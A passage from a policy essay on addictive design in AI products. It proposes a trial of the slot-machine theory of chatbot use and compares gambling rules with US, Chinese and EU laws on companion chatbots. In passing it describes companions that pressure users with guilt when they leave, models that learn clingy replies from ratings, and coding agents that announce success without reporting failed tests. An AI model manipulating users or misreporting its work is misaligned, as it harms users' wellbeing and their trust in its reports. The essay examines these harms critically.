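The variable and steady versions have to be equally good on average, or the trial will only show that people prefer better replies. The company could generate three safe replies to each message and have another model rank them. Users of the steady version would always get the middle one, and users of the variable version would get the best or the worst at random. Ratings from a pilot study could confirm that the averages match.

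Before each session, participants state how long they plan to stay. The main outcome is the average time per day they spend beyond that plan over two weeks, with days of no use counted as zero. The researchers should analyze all participants as part of the group they were assigned to, even those who give up on a slow version, because quitting is one of the effects being measured.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold:

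People in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

For a small effect of 0.2, the trial needs 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 people in each of the two groups compared, or 784 in total. Each of the eight versions then has 98 people. The same 784 people can test all three features, because each feature divides them into two equal groups. If a fifth might drop out, the company should recruit 980.

The slow version could make people overrun their planned time simply because the same conversation takes longer, which could hide any harm from the fast version. Someone who plans 20 minutes for 40 exchanges will need almost seven more minutes if each reply takes an extra ten seconds. By comparison, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is six minutes if the standard deviation of overrun is 30 minutes. Giving people a week to get used to their version before the trial begins should make their plans more realistic.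 Researchers could also count only the overrun that people regret the next day.

The slot machine theory also predicts that speed matters more when rewards vary. Reliably detecting that difference takes four times as many people, or 3,136, if immediate replies add 0.2 standard deviations of overrun in the variable version and nothing in the steady one.

| Result | What it would mean for the gambling analogy |
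|---|---|
| Immediate replies increase overrun, mainly when quality varies | Strong support |
| Immediate replies increase overrun equally in both versions | Support for speed, but not for unpredictable reward |
| Steady replies cause more overrun than variable ones | Evidence against it, and for reliable comfort as the attraction |
| Only the stopping cue makes a difference | Evidence against speed, and for missing stopping points as the problem |
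| No feature makes a difference | Evidence against it, at least for the average user |

With 392 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, so an estimate close to zero would rule out an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations but not serious harm to a few people. If immediate replies made 2% of users stay two hours longer than planned and didn't affect anyone else, the average would rise by only 2.4 minutes, or 0.08 standard deviations.

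### Looking for harm in account data

Companies have records of enough people to detect rarer harms. Gambling regulators already expect operators to monitor customers' accounts for signs of harm. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* (Delfabbro, Parke and Catania, 2023) reviewed 58 publications and found that patterns such as frequent deposits could predict who would close their account or ban themselves from gambling. Account data also show actual losses, which gamblers can underestimate by more than half in surveys.

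But closing an account is only a rough sign of harm, since customers also leave because they are bored or have found a better site. Only six of the 58 publications checked the account data against a separate questionnaire on gambling problems. Of the 58, 45 were mainly about which players were at risk, and only one was mainly about which products were risky.

For an AI product, possible warning signs include repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app, returning minutes after saying goodnight, and raising a spending limit several times in one evening. The company could ask a random sample of users whether they use the product for longer than they intended, regret using it or lose sleep because of it, and see which signs predict their answers. Timing and payment records might be enough, so the company may not need to analyse what people tell their AI companions.

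Even a good warning sign will mostly flag people who have no problem. Suppose 2% of users use a product compulsively, and the sign flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it flags 160 of the 200 compulsive users and 490 others, so only about a quarter of those flagged have a problem. A flag could justify showing an optional reminder or offering a time limit, but not locking someone out of their account.

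Account data are better suited to comparing versions of a product, because false alarms matter less when they are equally common among users of each version. A company planning faster replies could first give them to a random half of its users. To detect a rise in compulsive use from 2% to 2.5%, it would need accurate answers from about 14,000 people in each group, and more if it relied on warning signs alone.

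## Speed and reward rules, from slot machines to chatbots

Regulators often have to act before anyone has run such a trial. In February 2021 the Gambling Commission (2021) gave online casinos until the end of October to redesign their slots. It started with slots because players lost an average of £67 a month on them, more than on any other online gambling product. The average was £45 for betting on real events and £36 for casino products.

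| Rule for online slots | What it targets |
|---|---|
| At least 2.5 seconds from the start of one spin to the start of the next | Event frequency |
| No "turbo" or "slam stop" features that bring the result forward | The bet-to-outcome interval and the illusion of control |
| No autoplay | Losing track of play |
| No celebration of a return that is no larger than the stake | Losses disguised as wins |
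| A display of total losses or wins and of time played | Missing stopping cues |

Another rule, for all online gambling, stopped companies from letting customers cancel a withdrawal and bet the money instead. None of these rules makes wins more predictable, because unpredictable wins are essential to gambling.

The current standard, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 14*, also has a broader rule that would be easy to apply to other products. Gambling products must not actively encourage customers to continue after they have shown they want to stop, for example by offering a free game to someone who is leaving.

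The Gambling Commission has since extended the rules to other online casino games, such as roulette. Its *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* lists a minimum of five seconds per game, along with the bans on autoplay, faster results and celebrated losses. A game may show its result sooner if the next one can't start until the five seconds are up. The Commission allowed this to give developers flexibility, but a short game followed by a pause may not be as safe as one that lasts the full five seconds. In Harris and colleagues' experiment, players of a 4.5-second game were worse at holding back when it had a short spin and a pause than when it had one long spin.

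Stake limits for online slots followed, with a maximum of £5 a spin from 9 April 2025 and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 from 21 May 2025, according to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*. In the UK Government's *New £2 maximum stake for under 25s playing online slots*, ministers noted that online slots, unlike machines in casinos, had no legal maximum stake. Without one, the speed limit did not cap hourly losses. At 1,440 spins an hour and a house edge of 4%, the new limits cap the expected loss at £288 an hour, or £115.20 for the younger group.

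### Sounds that survived the ban

Myles and colleagues checked whether slots had stopped celebrating losses. In February and March 2024 they placed 1,904 bets, with their own money, on 26 popular slots at one large gambling site. The bets produced 203 real wins and 197 returns smaller than the stake, which are losses that a player could mistake for wins.

| Sound after a return smaller than the stake | Number of slots |
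|---|---|
| One that the slot also used for wins | 17 |
| One clearly different from its winning sounds | 5 |
| None | 3 |
| Unknown, because no such return occurred | 1 |

Some of the 17 played identical sounds after wins and losses. Others used part of the winning sequence, such as its final chime. The researchers judged the sound positive on 18 of the 22 slots that had one. They then asked 400 British slot players to classify recordings. On average, the players heard 15 of 19 such sounds as signalling a good outcome.

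The wording of the rule partly explains this result. The official guidance defines "celebrate" as using effects "associated with a win". A studio could therefore comply while playing a new fanfare after losses, as long as it never played that fanfare after a win. But only five of the 26 slots had a distinct sound, so at most five could have used this loophole. The other 17 seem to break the guidance, although a studio might argue that one chime from a longer tune is not a winning sound. Weak enforcement and doubt about partial tunes probably explain more of the result than the narrow definition does.

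The guidance also lists a "brief sound" as one way to tell players their result, so a studio that chooses silence follows the rule's aim but not its wording. Myles and colleagues suggest several remedies, including banning these sounds, playing the same negative sound after every loss, and clearly displaying each bet's net result. They would test any change first, since making losses more obvious could lead some players to chase them. Their findings come from a single operator, and others may have offered compliant versions.

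### The reward clause in American companion laws

In 2025, California's legislators tried to apply the theory of unpredictable reward to chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes an early version of the bill, SB 243. That version would have required operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The second half of that phrase nearly defines a variable-ratio schedule. The same clause also covered encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

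The clause was still in the bill that July. *Companion chatbots* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives unsolicited messages such as "I miss you" as an example of what the clause would prevent. Such a message works more by causing guilt than by offering a reward, which suggests that legislators were worried about manipulation in general and used the language of slot machines to describe it.

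The final law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), does not contain the clause. Most of the law concerns suicide, sexual content and telling users that they are talking to a machine. The only provision aimed at long sessions requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

Oregon revived the idea in a different form. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving minors a system of rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", whose purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time they spend with it. The words "or otherwise" extend the rule to any pattern of rewards. This wording suits AI companions better than California's, because a companion may comfort its users almost every time.

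The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques". They include prompting a minor to return for emotional support, mimicking a romantic relationship, encouraging secrecy from parents, and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. The first version of the bill would have prohibited such techniques outright, while the final version requires reasonable measures against them.

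| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Rewards and praise | No rule | No reward system meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise time | No excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use |
| When a user wants to leave | No rule | No simulated distress or appeals to guilt or sympathy | No simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment |
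| Notices during long sessions | Every three hours, with advice to take a break | Every three hours, with advice to take a break | Every hour, but only to say that the chatbot is not human |
| Which minors | Those the operator knows about | Those the operator knows about or has reason to suspect | Those the operator knows about, and users of chatbots aimed at minors |

All the rules in the table protect only minors, except for some of the notices that a chatbot isn't human. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* reports that each state exempts tools used only for productivity or technical assistance, although Washington does so only if the tool does not build a relationship and produce emotional responses. Most coding agents therefore fall outside these laws, as do feeds of AI-generated video, because they are not chatbots.

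### China and the European Union

China's rules protect adults too. Five government bodies issued them in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces them partly to discussion in China of American cases involving Character.AI. After that discussion, a Chinese standards body listed addiction to human-like AI among the risks in its September 2025 safety framework.

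Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* reports that the rules bar providers from catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction, or damages users' real relationships. Providers must remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and warn those who show signs of overdependence. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. A service must undergo a safety assessment when it launches and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service but does not rate emotional dependence separately.

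The first effect came around the day the rules began, when Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, closed their user-built characters after about ten days' notice. Some users lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives, and others lost characters they regarded as lovers. Smaller apps kept running, so people may have moved to them. Any rule that leads a company to withdraw a companion can cause the distress that people described on Reddit when their chatbots disappeared. A longer notice period would at least give users time to prepare.

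The European Union's main law on addictive design so far is the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their designs. In 2024 the European Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos, and TikTok agreed to withdraw the reward programme from the EU. The points were predictable, so a ban on unpredictable rewards alone would not have covered them. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the Act. It has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act, and its 2025 consultation covered addictive design in consumer products more widely. The Digital Services Act's risk duties depend on a platform's size, so they could apply to a feed of AI clips on a large platform but not to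 a small companion app.

### Three hard cases

A language model's output is partly random, so the same message from a teenager may earn warm praise one day and a plain answer the next. California's early wording would have covered this variation even though nobody designed it. That would have put the legality of nearly every companion chatbot in doubt, and a company could have complied by praising users every time, which would not help someone hooked on reliable comfort. Oregon's law covers only a system of affirmations with a purpose, so chance variation is not enough to break it. Washington's law covers praise only if it is excessive and designed to create attachment or prolong use.

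A badge for chatting seven days in a row is predictable, so it would have fallen outside the part of California's clause about unpredictable rewards, but the part about encouraging usage would have covered it. Oregon's law probably covers it too, since a streak has little purpose except to bring people back each day. Washington's list doesn't include badges, though a warning that a streak is about to end might count as suggesting that a minor needs to return frequently.

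Suppose a teenager says she is worried about an exam, and the companion asks which subject worries her most. Under California's early wording, even this question could count as encouraging a higher response rate. Oregon allows the question because it is neither a reward nor an affirmation. But Oregon's definition of a companion includes asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, so an app that asks them can fall under the law without breaking it.

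The timing of the question matters more than its wording. If the companion asks it just after the teenager says goodnight, the question may keep her up, but it breaks Oregon's rule on farewells only if it appeals to guilt or sympathy. The British gambling standard comes closer to covering such questions because it starts from the customer's wish to stop.

### Purpose, effect and foresight

A test of purpose makes the three cases easier to decide, and it doesn't restrict accidental variation or helpful questions. But the test is hard to apply because outsiders can't easily see why a company made a design choice. Internal emails and training targets could show the reason, but someone has to obtain them. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they evaluate the safety of their AI companions. According to Just Security, nearly a year later the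 inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

A company can also cause compulsive use without intending to. If it trains a companion to maximise the length of conversations, Oregon's test of purpose should apply, because the company is trying to increase the time users spend. But if it trains the companion on users' ratings and the model learns that clingy replies get high ones, use may become just as compulsive without the company having aimed for it.

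A test of effect would cover both. China's rule is close to such a test because it concerns catering that induces dependence. Washington's general description of techniques that "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" is also close, but several items on its list depend on purpose, with phrases such as "designed to". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* warns that terms such as "excessive praise" and "prolong use" are undefined and could cover harmless conversation.

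Effects are also hard to prove, because a family suing a company can't run a trial with thousands of users. The law would have to be based on harms such as lost sleep rather than time spent, or it would penalise companies for making a better product.

Britain's gambling standard offers a third test, prohibiting features that "could reasonably be expected to encourage" people to continue after they want to stop. A regulator can apply this test before anyone has been harmed and without reading a company's emails. The company's own experiments would also count as evidence. If it compares two farewell messages and finds that one makes more people stay up later than they meant to, it can reasonably expect the same result after launch. Companies might avoid running such experiments for this reason, so the test would work best alongside a duty to run them for major changes.

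### Which rules suit which products

| Rule | AI companion | Coding agent | Generative feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum delay | Little reason to expect a benefit | High cost to useful work | Mostly slows skipping |
| Break reminder | Worthwhile if it comes early enough | Worthwhile between tasks | Worthwhile if it comes early enough |
| Spending cap | Useful for gifts and extras | Useful if the user sets it | Useful for making clips, not for watching |
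| Accurate success signals | Hard to define | The best fit | Little to correct |
| Ban on guilt-inducing farewells | The best fit | Rarely relevant | Relevant mainly to notifications |

A minimum delay is the rule that follows most directly from research on event frequency, but it is also the rule that transfers worst to AI products. The delay saves the average slot machine player money, but it wastes a coding agent user's time whenever the average task is worth doing. A developer who sends 100 prompts a day would lose about 17 minutes to a ten-second delay, and a company with 1,000 such developers would lose about 278 hours a day. Some developers would open another agent while they waited, and results would then arrive as often as before. A better pause would appear only after several identical prompts had failed, when another attempt would probably waste time, and it would suggest adding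 information or doing the work by hand.

On a feed, a 2.5-second minimum would hardly affect someone who enjoys most of the clips. The earlier viewer watches good clips for ten seconds and skips dull ones after two. If 90% of the clips appeal, the rule cuts the number watched per hour from 391 to 389. If only 10% appeal, the number falls from 1,286 to 1,108, because the viewer has to spend an extra half-second on each dull clip. That might drive people away from a bad feed, but it would do little about a good one that keeps them up at night. The case for delay is also weak for companion chatbots if people return to them mainly for comfort.

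Break reminders impose little burden, so they need only a small benefit to be worthwhile. The American ones come too late for most people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an estimate that Character.AI users spend around two hours a day on the service, so an average user wouldn't see a three-hour reminder even if all of that time came in one sitting. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, California's law also doesn't specify how long a pause must be to reset the clock. If every pause does, a teenager who chats for 50 minutes five times a day gets no reminder in more than four hours of use. The social media users who got a pop-up after 15 minutes of scrolling typically stopped within seconds, although that experiment probably overstated the effect.

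Washington's hourly notice tells minors that the chatbot is not human, but people can feel guilty about leaving a chatbot even when they know that. A reminder at a stopping time the user chose in advance would be more relevant, and it would also work for a programmer who means to stop at 11 p.m.

Spending limits are among the better-supported gambling measures, since a $1 maximum bet in New South Wales reduced losses when slower machines did not. A legal maximum per task would make no sense for coding agents, because some expensive tasks are worth the money. A company could instead show an estimated price before each task and let users set a monthly limit that they can lower at once but raise only after a day's wait. Businesses that need more computing power urgently could opt out of the wait. The ban on cancelling gambling withdrawals follows the same principle, because it keeps people from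 reversing a decision to stop minutes after they make it.

Accurate success signals suit coding agents best, because a program's results can be checked. A rule could require an agent to report which tests it ran, which failed and what the task cost, instead of only announcing success. The British slots show how such a rule could fail. If it banned only the words "task complete", a company could switch to "all done". A regulator should therefore define a misleading signal by what users take it to mean, and could test this as Myles and colleagues did with their 400 listeners. No similar test exists for a companion's advice, which may look good for months before it turns out badly.

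A ban on guilt-inducing farewells suits companion chatbots for similar practical reasons. Auditors can already test farewells automatically, and letting people leave takes nothing useful away from the product. The ban should still allow a chatbot to respond if a goodbye sounds like a suicide threat. Oregon's wording allows this, because a referral to a crisis line is not simulated distress. Limiting the protection to minors is harder to justify, because several of the people who described such pressure to Chen and Hiniker were adults, and the British rule on gamblers who want to stop protects customers of every age. An adult who wants a character in a story to be sad at parting could choose that in the settings.

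### Free speech, cost and lawsuits

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, opposed California's original clause on free-speech grounds. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the foundation argued that a blanket restriction on rewards and engagement would face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. The foundation doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting what all users, especially adults, could experience.

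The evidence on AI companions supports part of that objection, because nobody knows how common compulsive use is. Oregon and Washington answered another part by limiting their rules to minors. The objection applies more to rules about what a chatbot says, since a court has to read its messages to decide whether its praise is excessive, than to spending limits or delays, which work the same way whatever it says. The rules that fit companions best are therefore among the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, although a ban on pressuring people who have said goodbye is much narrower than a ban on encouraging engagement.

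Trade groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill covered general-purpose chatbots. They asked whether a practice job interview would count as meeting someone's "social needs". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that it normally would not, but that people do form intense attachments to general-purpose chatbots, and cited a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. Chat logs from people who reported psychological harm support the committee's point, since most of those conversations were with GPT-4o, not a companion app.

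The trade groups also feared lawsuits over trivial faults, such as a reminder that fails to appear on time. California and Oregon allow damages of at least $1,000 per violation, so a fault that affected 10,000 teenagers could in theory cost $10 million. But each person suing would have to show an injury, which a single missed reminder might not cause. The groups preferred to have the state's attorney general enforce the law, who could give companies guidance on how to comply.

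Another objection was that rules for minors would reduce privacy by forcing companies to check everyone's age. California's final law largely avoids this by covering only users the operator knows are minors, but that gives companies a reason not to find out. Oregon's broader standard removes some of that incentive but encourages companies to guess people's ages from their conversations. Rules that protect all users, such as a ban on guilt-inducing farewells, would not require companies to know anyone's age.
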